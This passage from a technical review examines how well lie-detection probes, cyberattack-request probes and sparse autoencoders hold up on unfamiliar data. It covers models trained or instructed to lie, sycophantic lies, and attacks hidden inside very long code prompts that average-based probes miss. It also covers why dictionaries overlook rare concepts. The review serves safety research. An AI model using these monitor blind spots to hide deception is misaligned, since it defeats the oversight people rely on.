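| Follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The two probes do equally well on trained lies by AUROC. The Apollo probe still ranks a lie above an honest answer about three times in four, but its balanced accuracy is close to chance, so much of its drop in performance comes from a badly placed threshold. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold so that 1% of replies to ordinary instructions would trigger it. The threshold was also a problem in the original Apollo study, which reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. That figure fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected how the released code set the threshold.

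The two probes also fail for different reasons. The Apollo probe was still close to chance when a model was instructed, rather than trained, to keep the gender secret, so it seems to handle this style of lying badly in either case. The follow-up probe reached 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that training the model caused the probe's later drop.

Across 31 models, lies that models were instructed to tell tended to be easier to detect in more capable models, but nobody has shown the same for lies they were trained to tell. A language model that read the lying model's written reasoning detected trained lies best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

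### Does more varied training help?

The evidence on training probes with several kinds of lies at once looks contradictory. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or all three together, then tested them on four other kinds of situation. The probes trained on all three never performed best.

In one of those situations, a Mistral model denied knowing how to do something hazardous. A standard linear probe had an AUROC of 0.13, so it mostly ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on examples of this situation reached 0.95, but the comparison is imperfect because that probe used activations from a follow-up question. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents such denials in the opposite way to direct fabrications. The standard probe may also rely on a cue whose relation to lying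 is reversed here, since the lies in this dataset are refusals to help with something dangerous. Cooney and colleagues also found labelling errors in this kind of data.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) got a much better result from mixing datasets in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements, ranging from definitions and scientific facts to ethics and events in fiction. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but AUROC fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. AUROC was about the same on statements that followed an instruction to be dishonest, where the researchers counted a true statement as the lie because it violated what the user expected. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

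The results probably differ because of what each training mixture covered. Ying and colleagues included examples from every dataset they tested on, whereas Moustafa and colleagues tested on situations absent from their mixture. Ying's result therefore shows that one set of weights can work for all these kinds of lies, but it doesn't show that training on varied data is enough to find those weights. Ying and colleagues advise making the training data as diverse as possible while remembering that "coverage is never guaranteed".

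They also found a measure that almost perfectly predicts how well a probe transfers. It compares the probe's weights w(A) with the weights w(B) of a probe trained on the new data:

similarity = w(A)ᵀ Σ w(B) / √[w(A)ᵀ Σ w(A) × w(B)ᵀ Σ w(B)]

Σ is the covariance matrix of the new activations, which records how much they vary in each direction and which directions vary together. Differences between the weights don't affect the similarity if they lie in directions where the new activations never vary. Across pairs of datasets, this similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for a version that treats all directions equally.

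The formula is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. Since the probe trained on those data is nearly perfect, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with that probe's scores will also do well. The measure is useful for explaining a failure, but calculating it requires labels from the new dataset, so a developer can't use it to anticipate failures on a kind of lie for which there are no examples.

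### A million tokens of code

The way a probe combines token scores also affects what it reports on unfamiliar inputs. Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes for Gemini on prompts in which the harmful request sat before, after or between large collections of code. Comparable harmless prompts had an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. The simplest probe averages the scores of all tokens, which works only if the attack makes up a reasonable share of the prompt. If 100 tokens of attack score +2 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is about −1, so the prompt looks harmless.

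| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention, short training prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, long training prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first two probes are trained the same way and differ only in how they combine the scores. Taking the highest moving average finds nearly all the long attacks, so the learned direction was not the main problem. But false alarms rise from 0.5% to 13.6%, because a very long prompt has many chances to contain a few suspicious-looking tokens.

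Attention probes learn how much weight to give each token. Training one on long prompts solved both problems, but to avoid the cost of doing so, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and reports the highest one. Although they trained it only on short prompts, it did almost as well on long ones. They knew which shift to expect, so in effect they replaced a default that failed on long prompts with one that suits them.

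No probe was best under every shift. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, even though the training data included such conversations. The simple average missed 63% of them. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data.

Sending the probe's uncertain cases (8% of the total) to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, also gave a lower estimated error than either system alone, although the margins of error were wide. Only cases with scores near the threshold are sent, so an unfamiliar attack with a score far below the threshold never reaches the language model.

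### Which changes do probes survive?

Some probes perform well on new data, as Checkervarty's did for high-stakes situations and ordinary probes did in a Google DeepMind comparison covered in the next section. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe for cases where a model mixes up which obligation belongs to which party. The probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models, whether the new prompts had unfamiliar vocabulary, unfamiliar filler text or a different amount of interfering material. With two changes at once, the probe was still better in five of the six.

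Probes trained in one language can still work well in another. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found this for probes that detect when an AI agent has read malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document. Changes in how a computer runs the model matter even less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that changing the numerical precision or the number of prompts processed together flipped fewer than one in a thousand probe verdicts on prompts.

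In these results, how large a change looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it harms a probe. Translating a whole prompt did little damage, while replacing only the word "bomb" with "bread" left most probes wrong. Switching from one collection of maths problems to another also hurt a standard probe in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), where its AUROC was only 0.63 on the second collection. Describing each activation by its relation to a set of reference examples raised this to 0.75, but on average it did not improve probes that detect unsafe content.

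A better predictor is whether the change separates the label from something that accompanied it in training. New vocabulary in the *Legible Failures* experiment probably left the signs of an error where they were, so the old weights still worked. In the brackets test, truth and obedience implied opposite labels, and most probes' outputs matched obedience. This explanation also fits the experiment by Yoo and Skapars, in which the information was present but most of the probe's weight was elsewhere.

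Developers can test whether a probe relies on a cue by collecting examples in which the cue and the label disagree, but only if they already suspect that cue. Von Klinski and colleagues tested three: obedience, how likely the model was to give the answer, and the beliefs of a character it was playing. A follow-up probe in Gemma 4 passed all three tests almost perfectly but then scored 0.171 on the flat-earthers and medieval physicians, presumably because of a cue that nobody has identified.

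## What does a sparse dictionary do with a concept it never learned?

When an activation contains a concept that a sparse dictionary never learned, the dictionary can describe it only with the directions it has already learned. This is a problem for the hope, described in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), that a dictionary could list every feature in a model, which might let people check claims such as "a model will never lie". Dictionaries need no labels, however, so they might pick up concepts nobody was looking for, while a probe can detect only a property that someone has thought to label.

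### From an activation to a list of labels

A sparse autoencoder processes an activation x in three steps:

1. **Encoding** gives each latent a score, using the same formula as a linear probe: score = w·x + b, with separate weights for each latent.
2. **Thresholding** sets the latent's strength a to its score if the score is above a threshold, and to zero otherwise. Researchers say that a latent fires when its strength is above zero.
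3. **Decoding** multiplies each firing latent's direction d by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant c: x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + c.

The sum x̂ is an approximate copy of the activation. Whatever it lacks is the leftover error, e = x − x̂. Training minimises the average of this quantity over the fit set:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents that fire)

The first term is the squared length of the leftover, and the second keeps the number of firing latents low. These steps describe a design called JumpReLU, which Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. Top-K dictionaries, another common design, keep the k highest scores for each activation instead of using a threshold.

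People who use the dictionary see labels for the latents that fire and tend to assume that other concepts are absent. Suppose every threshold is 1, every direction has length 1, each latent's encoding weights equal its direction, and the constants are zero. If an activation of length 5 points in a direction that no latent has learned, each latent's score is 5 times the cosine of the angle between its direction and the activation.

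| Cosine with the nearest latent | Its score | What fires | Share of squared length captured | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.0 | the nearest latent, at 3.0 | 9/25 = 36% | the nearest latent's label |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | nothing | 0% | "absent" |

In the first case, the reader gets a label for a different concept. If the activation represents forged signatures and the nearest latent represents handwriting, the reader sees the label "handwriting", and the rest of the activation, which has length 4, gets no label. If two latents at right angles to each other each had a cosine of 0.6 with the activation, both would fire and together capture 72% of its squared length. The reconstruction would be much better, but the reader would still have no label for forgery.

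In the second case, the whole activation ends up in the leftover. A Top-K dictionary might behave differently, because the nearest latent fires at 0.5 if its score is among the k highest. That latent would capture only 1% of the squared length, but a reader would still see its label. By default, then, an unlearned concept gets either a neighbour's label or no label, depending partly on the dictionary's design.

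A cosine of 0.1 is about what chance would produce. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and the nearest of 16,384 random directions in that space typically has a cosine of about 0.08 with a given activation. With 524,288 directions, that cosine rises only to about 0.10. Real concepts probably have closer neighbours, since related concepts tend to share directions, but a larger dictionary won't contain a close match for a new direction by chance.

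### Why training passes over rare concepts

The training objective is an average over tokens, so a latent is worth more if its concept occurs often. Ignoring the penalty for firing, the gain from adding a latent is roughly:

gain = (share of tokens with the concept) × (reduction in squared error on those tokens)

In the first case above, a latent for the missing concept would remove a squared error of 16. If the concept occurs once in a million tokens, the average gain per token is 0.000016. A latent that reduces the squared error by only 0.01, but does so on one token in a hundred, has an average gain of 0.0001. If the dictionary had room for only one of these latents, training would favour the second, even if a safety team needed the first. Anthropic researchers estimated in 2024 that a dictionary would need around a billion latents to have one that uniquely represented a concept occurring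 once in a billion tokens.

Rare concepts also take longer to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average update to an isolated latent's direction is proportional to how often its feature is active. If the most common feature is a million times as frequent as the rarest, plain gradient descent takes at least a million times as long to correct the slowest errors as the fastest. Most dictionaries are trained with Adam, a more sophisticated optimiser, but under simplifying assumptions the slowest errors still take at least a thousand times as long.

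The effect also appears with images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a search for birds with purple underparts, which are very rare in the photo collection it used. None of the four images retrieved showed one, which the paper attributes to the dictionary having too few examples to learn a dedicated latent.

Vafaii and colleagues propose rescaling the updates to cancel the effect of frequency. On synthetic data with 16,384 known features, their method detected the rarest quarter better than any dictionary they compared it with. On Gemma 2 2B, they tested classifiers that used a single latent. With their method, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 78.9% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, while two standard designs gained about 0.6 points each. However, they didn't test rare concepts separately on Gemma, and the method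 needs more computation for each activation.

Another approach gives groups of latents different target frequencies, so that some must specialise in rare features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports a synthetic test with 128 true features. The method recovered all of them when the targets covered the true frequencies but only 3.9% when they did not. Someone who wants to cover a rare concept this way therefore needs to know roughly how rare it is. No method of this kind can learn a concept that never occurs in the fit set, because it has no examples to learn from.

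### Refusals in web text

The choice of training text can matter as much as the number of latents. In 2024, researchers trained two dictionaries on activations from a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using web text for one and chat conversations for the other. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. On chat data, the web-text dictionary explained 75% of the variance in the activations and the chat dictionary 81%, a difference that looks modest.

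The researchers then examined the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activation on harmful requests and its average activation on harmless ones. They needed more than 32 latents from the web-text dictionary to reconstruct it better than a single latent from the chat dictionary did. Of the three web-text latents that contributed most, one fired mainly on line breaks, often in text about chemistry, so its label would have been unlikely to suggest refusal.

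Explained variance averages over everything in a conversation, including grammar, names and punctuation, which web text covers well. Harmful requests addressed to an assistant are rare on the web, so a latent for them would reduce the training loss very little. Explained variance can therefore be high even when the concept of a harmful request is scattered over dozens of latents.

The text used to train the dictionary mattered more than the version of the model. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations for chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations for web text. The experiment used one small model and trained only one dictionary for each combination of model version and text, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

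### Harmful requests from unfamiliar sources

A scattered concept might not be a problem if a classifier could recombine the pieces. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in 2025 by training probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They then tested the probes on data from different collections, which included kinds of disguised requests that were absent from training.

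One study compared dense probes, which read the whole activation, with sparse probes, which read only a few latents. The researchers expected sparse probes to do better on new data because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should rely less on accidental cues. Instead, dense probes did better, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data. Probes on a single latent could not fit the training data. Sparse probes with about 20 latents did very well on held-out requests from familiar sources but distinctly worse on requests from new ones.

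The original dictionaries were trained on text that contained no replies by the chat model, so Smith and colleagues also fine-tuned them on chat conversations. This closed about half the gap to the dense probes. Adding the probes' own training prompts to the fine-tuning text made no clear difference.

They also trained probes on the dictionary's complete reconstructions, without limiting the number of latents. Here is how much AUROC these probes lost compared with probes on the original activations:

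| Dictionary | Loss on held-out familiar data | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original dictionary, the loss on new data was about 27 times the loss on familiar data. The part the dictionary failed to reconstruct evidently contained information that the probes needed for the new requests but hardly needed for the familiar ones.

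Smith and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the poor results of the sparse probes. The dictionary may lack directions that matter, harmful intent may not break down into a few simple concepts, or the dictionary may represent accidental cues just as cleanly as the real signal. The reconstruction results suggest that missing directions explain at least part of the problem, because probes trained on the reconstructions could use everything the dictionary had kept. These results don't show how much the other two explanations contribute.

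### A latent can be too narrow, or hard to find

A dictionary may have a latent with the right label and still miss the concept on new inputs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary probes with probes on latents, using eight datasets whose test prompts differed from the training prompts. Some test prompts were translations, for example, and others replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The probes on latents often did worse and scored lower on average.

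One task was to recognise whether a text mentions a living room. A single latent, labelled "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. Anyone who trusted the label would conclude that the French texts did not mention living rooms.

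They also considered whether the probes had relied on irrelevant latents. They had a language model rank the latents by how relevant their labels seemed, then kept only the highest-ranked one. This raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the probes had lost on the new prompts. In the living-room task at least, the main problem was that the relevant latent was too narrow.

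Conversely, a dictionary can contain a good latent, but a search on the training data selects a different one. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. They searched on 2,000 examples from a reading test, where a question is unanswerable if the passage lacks the answer. The best latents were right about 80% of the time on that test, and ordinary probes about 90%.

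Results varied widely on other kinds of questions. In one layer, several latents and the ordinary probe did well on equations with a missing variable. Some latents also did well on questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people, where the ordinary probe did badly, but these latents did poorly on yes/no questions about a passage. In an earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found latents that worked well for the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on the reading test had not selected them. Combining more of the selected latents improved results on the reading test, but did no better than the best single latent on the other kinds of questions.

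So a failed search doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks the concept. But finding the better latents requires labelled examples of the new kind of question. Heindrich's results are also less favourable to ordinary probes than the Google DeepMind team's.

### A fish left out of training

In these studies, nobody knows for certain which concepts the fit set contained. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) controlled this in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They trained dictionaries on an image model's activations for ten kinds of object, then again without one of them, the tench (a freshwater fish). They measured how well each dictionary's latents, alone or in combination, picked out tench, using F1, which combines precision (the share of selected images that are tench) and recall (the share of tench images selected).

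| Dictionary | F1 with tench in training | F1 without tench |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

When tench was in the fit set, a single Top-K latent reached 0.98. When it was left out, combinations of latents learned from the other nine classes could still detect much of the class. The best combination in the ReLU dictionary had a precision of 0.94 but a recall of only 0.61.

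This is better than a complete failure, but Zhang and colleagues used labelled pictures of tench to choose the combination of latents. Someone who did not know to look for the fish would see a handful of latents with other labels. Tench was also the easiest of the ten classes to separate with a flat boundary in the original activations. Leaving it out barely affected the other nine, so testing only those would not have revealed the gap.

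Zhang and colleagues also tested artificial activations that lay outside all the classes. When they included some of these points in choosing latents, only 2.2% of such points fell inside the regions selected for the image classes. They generated the points along random directions, which are rarely close to any latent. The rate could be higher for real unfamiliar objects, which are more likely to resemble something in the dictionary. Training never fixes a latent's boundaries outside the fit set, so the boundaries may or may not be useful there.

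### Better results with images

In some vision experiments, dictionaries help on new data. For *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on three image models using ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. They trained one linear classifier on the original activations and another on the latents, and tested both on unfamiliar kinds of images from ImageNet classes. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent, first without the dictionary and then with it.

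| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photos | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Deliberately difficult photos | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

The dictionary helped DINOv2 on three of the four sets but lowered its score by almost nine points on the other, artistic images. It helped CLIP on two sets and made ResNet worse on all four. Olson and colleagues suggest that ResNet did worse because it was trained only on ImageNet, so its activations were less general to begin with. They note that more tuning might have raised the scores of the classifiers without a dictionary.

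These are new styles of familiar concepts. Each dictionary was fitted to photos of all 1,000 classes, so it could learn latents for whatever the classifier needed, and a sketch of a whale may activate the same latents as a photo of one. The classifiers could also use every latent, unlike the sparse probes for harmful intent. The gains are therefore good evidence that a dictionary can still work after some changes in appearance, but little evidence about how it handles concepts it never learned.

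### Would another training run have found it?

Two dictionaries trained on the same model and data can differ if they start from different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if its encoding weights and its direction both matched those of the same latent in the other dictionary, with a cosine of at least 0.7. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with about 131,000 latents shared 30% of them. In the smaller Pythia 160M, dictionaries with about 33,000 latents shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

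The latents that fired least often were the least likely to be shared, which fits the argument about rare concepts. Many unshared latents still had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted fairly well where it fired. Its closest match in the second dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second dictionary would have no reason to suspect that the first latent could exist.

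Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more overlap between dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Most of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the choice of model, the part of it studied, and the size of the dictionaries, since larger ones tend to share fewer latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only the latents' directions, which is a looser test.

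Many latents were stable, reappearing in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group reappeared in almost none. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their labels more often described punctuation or fragments of words. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

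The individual unstable latents changed with the seed, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Different runs seem to divide this region differently. A dictionary that is missing a latent may therefore still contain the information, carried by several other latents with different labels.

Removing unstable latents does little damage on average across ordinary text, but some of them may still matter. A latent for a rare concept would have little effect on that average even if it were essential on the few inputs where the concept occurs. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable dictionaries by pooling several runs and keeping the latents that reappeared most often. These reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary dictionaries, but the selection probably removes some latents for rare concepts. To find such concepts, it may be more useful to keep the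 latents that only one run found and check them by hand.

### What a label leaves out

So far, the labels have mostly been assumed correct. Researchers usually produce them by giving a language model the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and asking what the passages have in common. The resulting label describes the latent's strong activations and is a guess about the weaker ones. In the worked example, the nearest latent fired at 3.0. If its strongest activations reach 30, nobody may have checked what it responds to at 3.0. Smith and colleagues observe that weak activations often make no obvious sense.

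Some labels are wrong even for strong activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The mistake would be understandable if most of the passages that activated the latent most strongly happened to mention Italian scientists.

Zhang and colleagues tested labels on a simple concept, the first letter of a token. They used 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and, for each letter in each dictionary, took the narrowest latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. At least 70% of the tokens the latent fired on started with the letter in only 5% of cases. In one dictionary, the latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A language model wrote a rule for the latent that scored 0.93 on a sample of held-out tokens but had an F1 of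 only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample had fixed numbers of each kind of token and didn't reflect their true proportions, which made broad rules look better than they were.

A correctly labelled latent may also fail to fire when its concept is present. This happens in feature absorption, where a more specific latent fires in place of the general one. For example, a latent for words starting with "s" might not fire on words starting with "st" because another latent fires on those instead. In one large Top-K dictionary, Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, a specific latent fired without the general one on 35% of a letter's tokens. So even for a concept the dictionary has learned, the general latent not firing is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

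Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing each label as a hypothesis. They consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples where the latent fired. A better test is whether the label predicts whether the latent fires on new positive and negative examples. The strongest tests use counterexamples and near misses, such as "listBox" for the letter "b".

### Keeping the leftover as an error node

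Researchers also build circuits whose components are dictionary latents, and they then have to decide what to do with the leftover. If they pass on only the dictionary's copy, they remove the leftover from the model, which is a form of zero ablation. To avoid this, many circuit methods keep it as an error node, a component without a label. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain how this works when a researcher edits a latent. If the edit changes the copy from x̂ to x̂′, the new activation is:

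x′ = x̂′ + e = x + (x̂′ − x̂)

The leftover is the same before and after the edit, so the effect comes only from the edit. In the worked example, switching off the nearest latent removes a component of length 3 and leaves the unlabelled component of length 4 in place. Without the error node, the researcher would remove both and might attribute the combined effect to the latent.

Anthropic's circuit-tracing method, published in 2025, also uses error nodes. It builds a replacement model in which dictionary-like components called transcoders stand in for the MLPs. For the prompt under study, error nodes add back whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, so the replacement gives the same output as the original model however badly the transcoders' latents describe the computation. The share of the output that depends on latents rather than error nodes is a better measure of the explanation.

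An error node preserves the effect of an unlearned concept without explaining it. Its value also comes from running the original model on a particular prompt, so it can't be carried over to another prompt. If someone drops the error nodes in order to predict what the model would do elsewhere, they are back to the dictionary's default. (An unusually large leftover might at least serve as a warning, which a later section considers.)

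### Discovery instead of detection

Peng and colleagues argue in "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts" (2025) that dictionaries should not be used for detection. Developers who have labelled examples of a concept can train a probe instead. A dictionary is useful when they don't know what they are looking for, because it gives them a list of candidates to investigate.

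Gaps in a sparse dictionary do less harm when researchers use it to find leads than when they use it as a detector. When a latent looks interesting, a researcher can check it by reading the passages that activate it. If the dictionary lacks a concept, the researcher misses a lead but has not certified anything as safe. A detector has to work on inputs nobody has checked, and people take the absence of an alarm as reassurance.

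Smith and colleagues found one such lead while preparing their data on harmful intent. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests fired on question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the probes. The correction also helped the dense probes, so their near-perfect results depended partly on a dictionary.

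Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find flaws in datasets. With a latent for punctuation, they found that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing were more likely to end in a full stop. With another, they found many ungrammatical sentences that were labelled as grammatical in a well-known dataset. But they could find both problems without a dictionary, for instance by running an ordinary probe over a large text collection and looking at where it scored highest. Smith and colleagues think this might have worked for their question marks too, though they are not sure they would have noticed the problem with only ordinary probes.

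## What happens when familiar features appear in combinations never seen before?

A dictionary can have a latent for every concept in an input and still misrepresent the input when those concepts occur together for the first time. One cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks but said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

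A space with 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another. If a network stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a surrogate that measures one feature also picks up part of any feature that overlaps with it. This interference does little harm as long as the overlapping features rarely occur together.

### Three features in a plane

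*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example in which three directions of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and set negative results to zero, much as an SAE's encoder does.

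| What is active | Reading for feature 1 | Reading for feature 2 | Reading for feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 1, and feature 2 at strength 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the fit set contains each feature only on its own. Every reading is exactly right, and a threshold of 0.6 looks safe. When features 1 and 2 occur together, both readings fall to 0.5 and the surrogate classifies both as absent. By default, it reads each feature as if no other were active. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would fix this case but not the one in the third row, where the weaker feature's reading is zero.

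The last row shows a different kind of failure, in which the three directions cancel out. The activation is then the same as when no feature is active, so no method could tell the two cases apart.

### Solving for the whole combination

In the second and third rows, the activation still contains the missing information. We can recover it by finding strengths that together reproduce the activation. For features 1 and 2, the strengths (1, 1, 0) do this. So do (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (2, 2, 1), because adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the activation. If strengths can't be negative, (1, 1, 0) has the smallest total, so choosing the smallest total gives the right answer here and also recovers the weak feature in the third row.

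This approach is called sparse coding, and a list of strengths is a code. Given an activation x and directions d₁, d₂ and so on, it finds the strengths that minimise:

½‖x − (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ × (|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

A standard algorithm, FISTA, starts with every strength at zero. It adjusts the strengths to reduce the leftover error, shrinks them all slightly towards zero, and repeats until they settle. It does this separately for each input, so if the directions are fixed, the result doesn't depend on which combinations occurred in training. An SAE's encoder learns to produce the strengths in one pass. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that this gives up some precision to save computation.

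Sparse coding can recover the true code if the directions satisfy a condition called restricted isometry, which requires that turning a code with few nonzero strengths into an activation roughly preserves the code's length. Two codes with at most k active features differ in at most 2k places. If two different codes of this kind produced the same activation, their difference would produce an activation of zero despite having a length above zero. This can't happen if the condition holds for codes with up to 2k nonzero strengths. The directions at 120 degrees don't satisfy the condition, because (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same activation. The true code can still be recovered in that example because negative strengths are ruled out.

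A linear probe can fail even when every sparse code produces a different activation, because one flat boundary may not separate them correctly. Suppose a probe has to report whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. Its fit set contains features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Only one flat boundary is right on all of these:

score = a₁ − a₃ − 0.5

Because the three directions add up to zero, the probe can ignore feature 2 only by subtracting feature 3's strength from feature 1's. This does no harm in training, where features 1 and 3 never appear together. But if feature 1 appears at 0.9 with feature 3 at 0.6, the score is −0.2 and the probe misses it. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe would miss three-quarters of the cases it should catch on this new pair and never raise a false alarm. For a safety monitor, misses are the worse kind of error.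 *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that all the errors are misses for a range of similar angles.

Linear probes also need more dimensions than sparse coding. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that the number of dimensions needed to read every combination of k active features accurately grows roughly with k² for linear readouts, but only with k for sparse coding. A typical model has 4,096 dimensions. For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that linear readouts need about 20,000 dimensions and sparse coding about 920.

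These figures are illustrative, since both leave out constant factors. The larger one also uses Garg's lower bound outside the range where it applies. With these numbers, the bound applies only to errors above about 2.2, which is more than the whole range of a feature that varies between −1 and 1. The theorem concerns the worst combination, and a linear probe may do much better on average.

### Withholding combinations on purpose

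Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each example had a few active features with random strengths between 0 and 1, and a random matrix compressed them into fewer dimensions. In one setting, 10 of 100 features were active and the activation had 47 dimensions. The task was again to say whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5.

In training, feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list. Examples without feature 1 could contain any of the others. Training therefore covered every feature, but never feature 1 together with any of the 50 in the second half. In the test on withheld combinations, feature 1 always appeared with features from that second half.

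They compared four families of method, along with a linear probe on the activations:

| Family | Source of the directions | How it reads an input |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | The true directions, or ones learned by sparse coding | Solves for each input |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned together with the encoder | One pass through the encoder |
| Frozen dictionary | The autoencoder | Solves for each input |
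| Refined code | The autoencoder | Solves for each input, starting from the encoder's answer |

Recovery is the average correlation between the strengths a method finds and the true ones, after matching latents to features. To measure accuracy, they trained the same kind of simple classifier on every method's codes. Most methods had high accuracy on familiar combinations, given enough dimensions. These are the main results for 100 features and at least 1,000 training examples:

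| Method | Recovery on familiar combinations | Accuracy on withheld combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding, true directions | at least 0.95 | about 97% |
| Sparse coding, learned directions | about 0.98 | 88% |
| Linear probe | not comparable | 68% |
| ReLU and Top-K autoencoders | about 0.35 to 0.45 | below the linear probe |

Guessing would be right about half the time on the withheld combinations. Sparse coding's lead over the probe varies with the setting. In a separate experiment with up to 500 features, sparse coding scored 92% and the probe scored 83%. As the number of examples grew from 100 to 100,000, the ReLU and Top-K autoencoders barely improved, and recovery with the JumpReLU autoencoder fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

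### Is it the directions or the encoder?

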